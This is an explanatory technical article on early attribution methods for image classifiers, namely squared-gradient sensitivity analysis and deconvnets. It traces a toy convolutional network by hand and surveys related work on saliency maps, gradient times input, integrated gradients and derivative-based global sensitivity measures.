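# Sensitivity analysis and deconvolutional networks: tracing a classifier's output back to its input values

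## What does it mean to attribute a classifier's output to its input values?

Sensitivity analysis and deconvolutional networks are two early methods that relate a trained image classifier's output to the individual pixels of one image. Sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of an output with respect to each input value and squares it. A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus attached to a trained classifier in 2013, runs the classifier's steps in reverse order, back to the pixels. Both methods produce one number for every input value. Assigning these numbers is usually called attribution, and an image that displays them is called a heatmap.

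*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) defines the task formally. Given an image x, a class c and the network's score S_c(x) for that class, each pixel is assigned a relevance between 0 and 1 according to its contribution to S_c(x). The class may be the correct one, or a wrong one whose score needs explaining. The relevance values are then laid over the image as a colour map, with low values in blue and high values in red. The range from 0 to 1 is mostly for display, since some methods produce negative or very large numbers before rescaling.

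People want heatmaps because a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons. Ayyar and colleagues cite a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs. Its accuracy on similar photographs would not reveal this, but a heatmap with red patches on the snow might. Whether it does depends on what the heatmap's values mean, which the word "contribution" doesn't specify.

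### Class scores and probabilities

A classifier takes an input and returns one number per class. The *Softmax Regression* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the example of a 2 × 2 pixel greyscale image and the classes cat, chicken and dog. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant called a bias. The class score, or logit, is the sum of each pixel times its weight, plus the bias. If the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the classifier's answer is chicken, the class with the largest score. A deep network has many layers between the pixels and the scores, but it also produces one score per class and picks the class with the largest.

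Class scores can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the example, the exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

Something goes missing in the conversion. Adding the same constant to all three scores leaves every probability where it was, so the probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Lower the cat and dog scores by 1 each, leave the chicken score alone, and the probability of chicken climbs from 0.69 to 0.86. Anyone who traced that probability back to the pixels would pick up evidence against cats and dogs along with evidence for chickens. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced this when they searched for artificial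 images that would represent a class. A search for high probability can succeed by pushing down the scores of the other classes, and the images they obtained that way were not visually prominent. They used the class score instead. (If the question is "why chicken rather than cat?", the difference between the two scores is of course the right thing to trace.)

### Two questions about one image

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish two questions about a photograph in which a network detects a car. The first is what makes this image more or less a car, and the second, which they consider more basic, is what makes this image a car. Answering the first means finding the pixels where a change would alter the score, while answering the second means dividing the image's existing score among its pixels.

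The pixels that would change a score most need not be the ones that produced it. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird, which would most probably raise the rooster score. But the flowers are a poor explanation of the current score, because the signs of a rooster are its red comb and wattle, not yellow flowers. This is an argument about what should happen, but simple arithmetic shows the same distinction. Suppose the score is 5a + b, where pixel a has the value 0 and pixel b the value 4. Increasing a by 1 would raise the score by 5, while increasing b by 1 would raise it by only 1, yet the current score of 4 comes entirely from b.

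That last step assumes that a value of 0 means there is nothing to explain, and so it compares the image with an all-black one whose score is 0. The second question generally needs a reference like this, because dividing up a score means saying what it departs from. Montavon and colleagues use a "root point", an input at which the function is zero. Black is a reasonable choice for some pictures, but it is a poor one for a photograph of a tunnel entrance, where the dark pixels may be the evidence. The question about change needs no reference, since it concerns only the image and small changes to it.

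Both questions are about how the network's output depends on its input. Montavon and colleagues call a description of this dependence a functional understanding, and they leave aside what the network's internal parts represent.

### Derivatives and backpropagation

Partial derivatives make the question about change exact. The partial derivative of a function with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, f = (a + 2b)² is 9 at a = 1 and b = 1. Raising a to 1.01 increases f by 0.0601, about six times the increase in a. This ratio approaches 6 as the increase in a shrinks, so the partial derivative with respect to a is 6. The partial derivative with respect to b is 12. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives, here (6, 12). It depends on the point where it is computed, and at a = 2 and b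 = 2 it is (12, 24).

Backpropagation is an efficient way to compute a gradient. The example has two steps, u = a + 2b and then f = u². At u = 3, f changes 6 times as fast as u, while u changes as fast as a and twice as fast as b. By the chain rule, multiplying the rates along each route gives the derivatives of f, which are 6 × 1 = 6 for a and 6 × 2 = 12 for b. If an input reaches the output by several routes, its derivative is the sum of their products.

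A network is a long chain of such steps. The forward pass computes the output and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts with a 1 at the chosen output and goes back layer by layer, multiplying by the local rates of change and adding where routes meet. This saves work because shared factors, like the 6 above, are computed only once. For a 28 × 28 image, nudging the pixels one at a time would take 784 additional forward passes, whereas backpropagation computes all 784 derivatives in a single backward pass. Dive into Deep Learning's *Calculus* gives the same reason for using backpropagation in training, where the variables are a network's millions of weights. For a heatmap, the weights stay fixed and the pixels are the variables.

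### A network small enough to work by hand

A convolutional network slides small sets of weights across an image, so that the same detector operates at every position. Such networks drove the breakthrough on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* still counts them as a cornerstone of computer vision, alongside the newer vision transformers. The network defined here is a miniature of the type, with a single row of five pixels as its input:

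x = (0, 1, 3, 2, 0)

Its first layer is a convolution with two filters, A = (1, −1) and B = (−1, 1), and no biases. Each filter covers two neighbouring pixels, so it fits in four positions. At position 1, filter A multiplies the first pixel by 1 and the second by −1 and adds the products, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. The other three positions give 1 − 3 = −2, 3 − 2 = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The resulting row, (−1, −2, 1, 2), is the feature map of filter A. Filter B has the opposite signs, so its feature map is (1, 2, −1, −2). In mathematics, a convolution flips the filter before sliding it, but deep learning uses the same name for the operation without the flip.

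Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* uses the same filter (1, −1) as an edge detector. On a picture with a black band between two white areas, it gives 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. So filter A measures how much brightness falls from left to right, and filter B measures how much it rises.

The next step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The result is (0, 0, 1, 2) for A and (1, 2, 0, 0) for B.

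Max pooling then replaces each small window of a feature map with its largest value. The windows here are positions 1–2 and positions 3–4, so A shrinks to (0, 2) and B to (2, 0). Pooling makes a network tolerant of small shifts. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* demonstrates this with a map that contains a single 1: moving the 1 to the neighbouring column doesn't change the output as long as the 1 stays inside its window. This tolerance also makes the output harder to trace back, because the pooled value doesn't identify the position it came from. Recording that position, called the switch, during the forward pass solves this problem. Filter A's switches are positions 1 and 4, and filter B's are positions 2 and 3. Positions 1 and 3 come from windows that hold only zeros, where the switch is the first position by convention.

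The output layer multiplies the two pooled values of A by 1 and 2, and those of B by −1 and 0. The class score is

(1 × 0) + (2 × 2) + (−1 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 2.

| Step | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Convolution | (−1, −2, 1, 2) | (1, 2, −1, −2) |
| ReLU | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Max pooling | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Switches | positions 1 and 4 | positions 2 and 3 |
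| Output weights | (1, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Weighted sum | 4 | −2 |

A fall in brightness raises the score, twice as much in the right-hand window as in the left-hand one. A rise lowers the score in the left-hand window and has no effect in the right-hand one. A second class would have its own four output weights on the same pooled values, and softmax would compare the two scores.

The network has no biases, so doubling every pixel doubles the score from 2 to 4, as in the row (0, 2, 6, 4, 0). An all-black row scores 0, which makes black a natural reference for explaining the score of 2. Montavon and colleagues single out ReLU networks without biases for this scaling property. The property generally fails for networks with biases, which most working networks have.

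### The layers in reverse

Each of these layers has a simple backward step in ordinary backpropagation. A ReLU passes a derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and sets it to 0 if its input was negative. The function has no derivative at zero, and *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) follows a common convention in using 0 there. None of the eight convolution outputs in the small network is zero, so the convention does not matter here.

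Max pooling passes the whole derivative to the position of the largest value in each window and none to the other positions, because small changes to the other values don't affect the output. In a 3 × 3 example from Dive into Deep Learning, five of the nine entries are never the largest in any window, so changing them slightly leaves the output unchanged. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the position of the largest value is the same as the deconvnet's switch.

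The convolution takes a little more work. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write a convolution as a matrix that is mostly zeros, with the filter's weights repeated along its rows. For filter A the matrix has four rows, one per position, and five columns, one per pixel:

```
1  −1   0   0   0
0   1  −1   0   0
0   0   1  −1   0
0   0   0   1  −1
```

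Multiplying this matrix by the five pixels gives the four outputs. The backward pass multiplies by the transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and so turns four numbers into five. This operation, the transposed convolution, is easier to picture without the matrix, as scaling a copy of the whole filter by each of the four values, placing each copy at the position its value came from, and adding the copies where they overlap.

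Many writers call this operation "deconvolution", hence the name "deconvnet". Dumoulin and Visin advise against the word because a mathematical deconvolution undoes a convolution, while a transposed convolution restores the input's shape but generally not its values. Feeding filter A's outputs, (−1, −2, 1, 2), through the transpose gives (−1, −1, 3, 1, −2), which has five entries like the input (0, 1, 3, 2, 0) but matches it only in the middle. No backward step could determine the input from those four outputs alone, because filter A computes only differences between neighbours, and the much brighter row (10, 11, 13, 12, 10) produces the same outputs.

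## How does a squared partial derivative score an input?

Sensitivity analysis gives input number i the score

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

Here f is the chosen output, usually a class score, and the derivative is evaluated at the image x. A backward pass through the small network gives all five derivatives. It starts with a 1 at the class score and multiplies it by the output weights, which gives 1 and 2 for filter A's pooled values and −1 and 0 for filter B's. Max pooling sends each number to the position of its switch, giving (1, 0, 0, 2) for A and (0, −1, 0, 0) for B. The ReLU then sets the 1 at A's first position to 0, because the convolution output there was negative. The transposed convolution turns the remaining 2 at A's position 4 into 2 × (1, −1) on pixels 4 and 5, and the −1 at B's position 2 into −1 × (−1, 1) on pixels 2 and 3. The gradient is therefore (0, 1, −1, 2, −2), and squaring its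 entries gives the sensitivity scores.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Derivative | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Sensitivity score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Pixel 5 is black, yet it ties with pixel 4 for the highest sensitivity score. Brightening it would reduce the drop in brightness from pixel 4 to pixel 5, which has an output weight of 2. Pixel 5's current value is not a factor in the score.

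### Where the square comes from

Squaring discards the sign of the derivative, so it needs a reason. One comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates f near x by a linear function:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Σ (∂f/∂x_i) · d_i

Each d_i is a small change to one input. For the small network, the expansion is exact as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.25. Within that range, the same ReLUs stay active and the relevant switches don't change, so the class score is x₂ − x₃ + 2x₄ − 2x₅.

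Among all changes of the same overall length (the square root of the sum of the d_i²), the one that raises the score most is proportional to the gradient. It moves pixel i by an amount proportional to that pixel's derivative, and each unit of movement raises the score by the derivative, so the pixel's contribution to the increase is proportional to the derivative squared. In the small network, a change of length 0.1 can raise the score by at most 0.316. Pixels 4 and 5 each contribute 40% of that increase, and pixels 2 and 3 each contribute 10%.

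The squared derivative also measures how much random noise in an input contributes to the variance of the output. Suppose every input receives a small independent disturbance with variance σ². By the Taylor expansion, the output shifts by about the sum of the disturbances, each multiplied by its derivative. Multiplying a random quantity by a number multiplies its variance by the square of that number, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The variance of the output is therefore about σ² Σ R_i, of which input i contributes σ² R_i. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, the small network's score has a variance of 0.025, of which pixels 4 and 5 cause 0.01 each and pixels 2 and 3 cause 0.0025 each. Absolute derivatives give the pixels' separate effects as standard deviations, which don't add up in this way. Their sum is 0.3, almost double the score's true standard deviation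 of 0.158.

This reading assumes that the disturbances have equal variances and are independent. If the variances differ, each R_i must be multiplied by the variance of its own input's disturbance before the shares are compared. If the disturbances are not independent, their effects can reinforce or cancel each other. Real changes to a photograph, such as better lighting, usually affect many pixels together. In the small network, adding the same amount to all five pixels leaves the score at exactly 2 because the derivatives sum to zero, even though four of the pixels have positive sensitivity scores.

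### What the scores add up to

The sensitivity scores of an image sum to the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f‖². In the example, this sum is 10, while the class score is 2. Montavon and colleagues therefore describe the scores as dividing up the function's local variation rather than its value. Doubling every pixel doubles the class score but doesn't change the gradient or any of the five sensitivity scores. Adding a constant bias of 100 to the class score wouldn't change them either.

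Multiplying each derivative by the input's value does divide up the class score, at least in this network. Montavon and colleagues derive this product from a Taylor expansion around a root point, where f is zero. Each input's share is the derivative at the root point times the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root point. For most functions, the higher-order terms leave a remainder, so the explanation is only partial. For a ReLU network without biases, there is no remainder. Shrinking the image towards black shrinks every convolution output in proportion, so the ReLUs and switches stay in the same state and the same linear formula continues to hold. The root point can therefore be chosen arbitrarily close to black, and the shares simplify to gradient times input.

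For the small network these products are (0, 1, −3, 4, 0), which sum to 2. The products for pixels 4 and 5 add up to filter A's contribution of 4, and those for pixels 2 and 3 add up to filter B's contribution of −2. Pixel 3, the brightest in the row, has the most negative product because it creates the rise in brightness that filter B penalises, but its sensitivity score is only 1. Pixel 5 has the joint highest sensitivity score, but its product is zero. As Montavon and colleagues put it, a feature counts under gradient times input only if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

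A drawback of gradient times input is that it depends on what zero means. Subtracting 2 from every pixel changes the row to (−2, −1, 1, 0, −2). The small network responds only to differences between neighbours, so its score is still 2 and its gradient is the same. Gradient times input, however, is now (0, −1, −1, 0, 4), and the credit of 4 has moved from pixel 4 to pixel 5. This matters because many networks receive centred images. Simonyan and colleagues trained theirs on such data, where zero stands for an average value rather than black. Biases can also keep the products from summing to the score. If the small network had a bias of 7 at its output, the score would be 9, but the products would still sum to 2.

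### Three colour values, one pixel

A pixel in a colour image has red, green and blue values, so it has three derivatives, but a heatmap needs one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three absolute derivatives and call the resulting image the class saliency map. Montavon and colleagues suggest adding the pixel's three relevance scores, which in sensitivity analysis are the squared derivatives.

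In greyscale images this makes little difference. Absolute values and squares rank the pixels in the same order, though squares exaggerate the contrast. For pixels 2 and 4 of the small network, the ratio is 1 to 2 in a saliency map and 1 to 4 in sensitivity scores. In colour images, the order of two pixels can be reversed. If one pixel has the derivatives (3, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2), the maximum ranks the first pixel higher (3 against 2), but the sum of squares ranks the second higher (12 against 9).

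Each answer is correct for a different kind of change. If only one colour value of a pixel may change, (3, 0, 0) allows the larger effect on the score. If all three values receive independent noise, (2, 2, 2) causes more variance in the score. Adding the absolute values, which gives 3 and 6, suits a third case, where every colour value may shift by up to the same amount in whichever direction raises the score.

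Unlike taking the maximum, summing the squares keeps the image's total at ‖∇f‖². This is useful because one can add up the scores inside a region and report the region's share of the total. Montavon and colleagues mention that Lapuschkin and colleagues pooled relevance scores this way, over the box around an object and over the rest of the image, to measure how much a classifier relied on the object's surroundings.

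### From dataset averages to a map of one image

Derivative scores are older than image heatmaps, and their early users mostly wanted to know which inputs a network could do without. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, appended a paper on this problem, written with Malinowski and Cloete. They computed the derivative of every output with respect to every input at every training example, and then needed one number per input for the whole training set. They proposed three:

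- The mean square fits the way the network learns, since training minimises a mean squared error.
- The mean absolute value may work better when the derivatives differ greatly in size.
- The maximum protects an input that matters in only a small percentage of the examples, but a few noisy examples can make a useless input look important.

Inputs with different units also need rescaling first, for example by their range. They can then be sorted by score and cut off at the largest gap between scores.

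In Zurada's first test, three of the four inputs affected the outputs. The fourth got low scores, and a network retrained without it reached the same accuracy in fewer training cycles. Deleting one of the other three left the mean squared error at about 0.25, against a target of 0.001. The second test had 20 inputs and noisy data. All three measures produced the same ranking, which placed two inputs with a deliberately weak influence below some that had none. A low average is therefore decent evidence that an input is dispensable, but it cannot distinguish a weak influence from noise.

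*Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability* (Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek, 1995) applied derivatives to whole networks, relating a network's ability to generalise to how strongly its output reacts to small input changes. Ecologists then used the method to find out which environmental variables drove a network's predictions. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven techniques for this, including partial derivatives and a calculation from the connection weights. Olden, Joy and Death responded in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004) with simulated data, where the researcher knows beforehand which variables matter.

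Averaging the derivatives with their signs can go badly wrong, which is why squares or absolute values are needed. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, fitted a network to daily electricity demand in Madrid. In summer demand goes up with temperature because of air conditioning, and in winter it goes down with temperature because of heating, so the derivatives have opposite signs and partly cancel. A simulated example in the same article is cleaner. The output is X₁² − 0.5·X₂ plus a little noise, a third input X₃ does nothing, and all inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The average derivative comes out at −0.005 for X₁ and −0.003 for the useless X₃. The mean squares are 3.78 and 0.0009. (For the exact function, without the errors of a trained network, the mean square for X₁ would be 4.)

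Squaring the derivatives solves the cancellation problem, but the resulting score still describes the dataset as a whole. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, called this an ensemble view and sought to explain a classifier's answer for one particular case. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at that case, with the signs kept. With two classes, a positive entry means that increasing the feature would make the positive class more probable, and the entry's size gives the strength of the effect.

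Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier to separate the flower species Iris versicolor from a class containing both Iris setosa and Iris virginica. It assigned each flower by its four nearest neighbours in the training data. This rule has no useful derivative, so they fitted a smooth classifier that approximated its output and differentiated that instead. The derivative vectors showed that setosa flowers differ from versicolor by their smaller petals and virginica flowers by their larger ones. An average would hide that petal size matters in opposite directions for the two species.

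Sensitivity analysis can also differentiate a class's probability instead of its score. With two classes, the gradient of one class's softmax probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two scores. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so it shrinks the gradient as the classifier becomes more certain but doesn't change the proportions between its entries.

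Photographs are a further reason to look at cases one by one, because the same pixel may show sky in one picture and fur in the next, so an average for that pixel has little meaning. Simonyan and colleagues, who cite Baehrens's work as a similar earlier technique, computed saliency maps for a convolutional network that distinguished 1,000 classes. They argued that in a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion at a given image is a linear approximation whose weights are the derivatives. For each image, they averaged ten maps computed from cropped and reflected versions of it.

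The linear case is less obvious than Simonyan and colleagues make it sound. A large weight on a black pixel contributes nothing to the class score, so one could just as well define importance as weight times pixel value, which is gradient times input. The weight alone measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed. They acknowledge this in a second interpretation, that the map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object and relied on this in an object-localisation contest.

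The term "saliency map" had an earlier, different meaning in neural network research. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, defined an input's saliency as the change in the training cost when that input is removed. Their inputs were two sets of 64 brain scans, each set from eight people scanned eight times. The first set had 34,863 active volume elements (voxels) per scan. Its network predicted how often a person moved their eyes, and the saliency map highlighted the visual cortex. The network for the second set distinguished rest from a finger-movement task, and its map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex.

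Strictly, this definition would require retraining the network once for every voxel, so Mørch and colleagues skipped the retraining and approximated the change in cost with a Taylor expansion. Their maps share some mathematics with Simonyan's but measure something different. They estimate the effect of removing an input, which is a large change, whereas a derivative describes the effect of a tiny one. The training cost also depends on the correct answers for all the training examples, so the method produces a single map for the whole network. This suits brain scans, because a given voxel shows roughly the same part of the brain in every scan.

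### What an average of squares can establish

When each input has a fixed meaning, averaging R_i over the data helps show whether the function depends on input i. If the mean squared derivative is zero, the function doesn't depend on that input anywhere in the data's range. But a trained network is never perfectly flat, so even a useless input gets a small positive average, and deciding which inputs to ignore requires a threshold.

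Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, turned this into a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that the mean squared derivative of the true relationship behind the data is zero. They worked out how the network's estimate behaves under that hypothesis as the dataset grows, which gives a threshold for calling an input significant. They square the derivatives so that positive and negative values don't cancel out, the measure stays differentiable, and large values stand out from small ones.

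They tried the test on simulated data with eight inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

Y = 8 + X₁² + X₂X₃ + cos(X₄) + exp(X₅X₆) + 0.1·X₇ + noise

The formula deliberately omits X₈. After training on 100,000 examples, the network's average squared derivatives were 1.31 for X₁, 0.332 for X₂, 0.0101 for X₇ and 0.0000042 for X₈. The exact values for the true function are 1.33, 0.333, 0.01 and 0, so the network had learned the function's derivatives well, as well as its values. In all 250 simulated datasets, the test detected all seven relevant inputs. An ordinary linear regression detected X₁ in only 7% of them, because X₁² rises on both sides of zero and has no overall slope.

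The test should wrongly declare X₈ significant in about 5% of datasets, but it did so in 35% with one way of computing the threshold and in none with another. Horel and Giesecke suspect that the first method underestimates how much the estimate varies. The averages were accurate here, but whether X₈ counted as significant could depend on how the threshold was computed.

Using the second calculation, they analysed 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 input variables. The previous sale price had the largest average (1.640), followed by land area (1.615) and month of sale (1.340). The floor area of the house averaged only 0.0566, probably because a partial derivative holds the other inputs fixed, and a house's previous price and tax assessment already reflect its size. Buyers may therefore still care about floor area despite its low score. The theory covers networks with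 a single hidden layer of sigmoid units, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, so it does not extend to deep image classifiers.

An average of squares also limits how much an input can matter when it varies over its whole range and not just slightly. The usual measure of this is the total Sobol index, the fraction of the output's variance that involves a given input, either alone or in combination with others. One can compute it by redrawing that input at random, leaving the others alone, and taking half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, extended an inequality that Sobol and Kucherenko had proved for uniform and normal inputs:

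total Sobol index of input i ≤ C · ν_i / D

Here ν_i is the mean of R_i over the input distribution and D is the variance of the output. The constant C depends on the distribution of input i. It is the input's variance for a normal distribution, and (b − a)²/π² for a uniform distribution between a and b. The proof uses a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the average square of a mean-zero function by a constant times the average square of its derivative.

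We can check the bound on the function X₁² − 0.5·X₂ from the *NeuralSens* example. With standard normal inputs, C is 1 and D is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. For X₂, the mean squared derivative is 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11, which equals its Sobol index. For X₁, the index is 2/2.25 = 0.89, but the bound is 4/2.25 = 1.78. This bound is correct but uninformative, since no fraction of the variance can exceed 1.

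Lamboni and colleagues found the same mixture in a standard test function with 20 inputs, of which only the first ten have much influence. For one input the bound was 0.209 and the index 0.173, and for another both were 0.029. For a third the bound was 7.98 and the index 0.165. A low mean square guarantees that an input has little influence, but a high one may come from steep, tiny ripples that hardly affect the output's overall variance. The mean square is therefore suitable for screening out unimportant inputs, which was Zurada's purpose, but less suitable for ranking the important ones.

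Screening inputs this way is supposed to take less computation than estimating Sobol indices, but the saving depends on how one computes the derivatives. Lamboni and colleagues estimated them by changing one input slightly at a time, which took 210,000 runs of the function, while a single estimate of the Sobol indices from equally large samples takes about 220,000. For a neural network, backpropagation does achieve the saving, which grows with the number of inputs.

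The screen's usefulness also depends on the constant, as *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) stresses. Some heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, have no finite constant. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) handles these cases by weighting the squared derivatives before averaging them, and *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) continues this line of work. The bound of Lamboni and colleagues also requires independent inputs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly dependent, so the bound does not directly apply to image heatmaps.

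Zurada had also listed two alternatives to the mean of the squares, the mean absolute derivative and the maximum, and for a long time researchers chose among the three without much justification. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, showed what each choice assumes. They perturb one input variable in every example of a dataset and look for the perturbation that changes the outputs most, relative to its size. The answer depends on how one measures size across the dataset. If every example may be perturbed by up to the same small amount, adding the absolute output changes gives a result proportional to the mean absolute derivative, while taking the root of the sum of their squares gives one proportional to the root mean square derivative. If both the perturbations and the output changes are measured by the root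 of a sum of squares, the largest relative change comes from perturbing only the most sensitive example, and the result is the maximum absolute derivative.

These measures all come from raising the absolute derivatives to a power α, averaging them, and taking the α-th root. A power of 1 gives the mean absolute value, 2 gives the root mean square, and the result approaches the maximum as α grows. Plotted against α, the result is a curve that never falls and is flat only if the absolute derivative is the same at every example. If the curve starts low and climbs steeply, the input matters a great deal for a few examples.

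Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues illustrate this with the function X₁² + 2·X₂ + 0.1·∛X₃ and 50,000 random examples. Measured by the root mean square of its partial derivative, X₃ is nearly irrelevant compared with X₁ and X₂. But a cube root is extremely steep near zero, so at the examples where X₃ is closest to zero, the output is more sensitive to X₃ than to either other input. Someone who prunes inputs by mean squares could discard X₃. The example is extreme, because the derivative is infinite at zero and the mean square would keep growing with the number of examples instead of converging.

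A more realistic example is a network trained on 1990 census data to predict house prices in California. Its average sensitivity to latitude was lower than to longitude, yet in some places the predicted price was more sensitive to latitude than to any other input. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues suggest that moving a short distance north or south in those places may lead from expensive blocks to much cheaper ones, perhaps from the first row of houses behind the beach to the second.

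## What can a squared partial derivative miss or misstate?

Scoring one image at a time avoids averages that hide exceptional cases, but a single image's sensitivity scores can also mislead, most simply because squaring removes the sign. In the small network, pixels 2 and 3 both have a sensitivity score of 1, although brightening pixel 2 raises the class score and brightening pixel 3 lowers it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) left saliency maps out of its comparison of methods because absolute values, like squares, mix evidence for a class with evidence against it.

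Keeping the sign is easy but only partly helps, because a negative derivative is not necessarily evidence against the class. Pixel 5 has a derivative of −2, yet its blackness is part of the fall in brightness that supports the class. In photographs, the sign also depends on the lighting. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found signed derivatives useful for handwritten digits, which are always white, but got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet. They suggest this may be because a ball is still a ball whether it is darker or brighter than its background. Brightening the ball would increase the contrast against a dark background but reduce it against a bright one.

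Sensitivity scores also depend on units. Suppose a model's predicted house price rises by 2,000 euros for each additional metre of street frontage. With frontage in metres, the sensitivity score is 4,000,000. In centimetres, the derivative is 20 and the score is 400, which is 10,000 times smaller. Multiplying each score by its input's variance removes the discrepancy, since the variance is 10,000 times larger in centimetres. Gradient times input avoids the problem because the input's value grows by the same factor as the derivative shrinks. Pixels normally share one unit, but many networks receive images whose colour channels have been divided by different constants. Doubling one channel's constant quadruples its sensitivity scores.

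### Flat regions

A derivative can be zero at an input that plainly matters. Take the function

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

and think of x₁ and x₂ as two signs of a cat, either of which is enough. At (0.4, 0.4) the output is 0.8 and both derivatives are 1. At (1, 1) there is more evidence and the output reaches its maximum of 1, but both derivatives are 0, and so are both sensitivity scores. The function has saturated. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind and point out that removing one input at a time fails as well. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1.

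Their remedy, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference instead of looking at tiny changes. The network computes f as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), so the output rises by 1 between the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). DeepLIFT splits this rise between the inputs by working back through the network. At each ReLU, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. Here the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 1/2, whereas the derivative at (1, 1) is 0. Each input therefore receives 0.5.

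Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, keep the ordinary derivative but evaluate it at many points. Their method, integrated gradients, averages each derivative along the straight line from a reference x′ to the input x and multiplies it by the distance that input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half, so each input again gets 0.5. The shares always add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line.

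Neither remedy settles how to divide credit in general. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. Switching the inputs on one after the other and averaging over both orders gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others found counterexamples to this claim, and proves uniqueness from different sets of assumptions.

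The zero scores at (1, 1) are still correct as measures of sensitivity, since no small change to either input affects the output there. Complete saturation requires a bias, such as the 1 inside the ReLU above. In a ReLU network without biases, the products of each input and its derivative sum to the class score, so if the class score is nonzero, at least one derivative must be nonzero.

### Confident probabilities

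Softmax also creates flat regions, because it shrinks the gradient of a probability as the classifier becomes more certain. Squaring makes this worse. With two classes, the squared derivative of a probability is about 0.0001 times that of the difference between the class scores when the probability is 0.99, compared with 0.0625 times when it is 0.5. The same dependence of the score difference on a pixel therefore looks 638 times weaker in the image classified with 0.99 probability. Rescaling each heatmap for display hides this difference, but the images about which the classifier is least certain will dominate an average of the unscaled values over many images.

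With more than two classes, the proportions between pixels can change too:

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

Here p_k is the probability of class k and S_k is its class score. The sum weights every class by its current probability, so the most likely rivals have the most influence on the map. When the classifier is highly confident, the two terms in the brackets nearly cancel. The gradient of the training loss contains the same difference, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, warn that leftover noise from training can then dominate that gradient.

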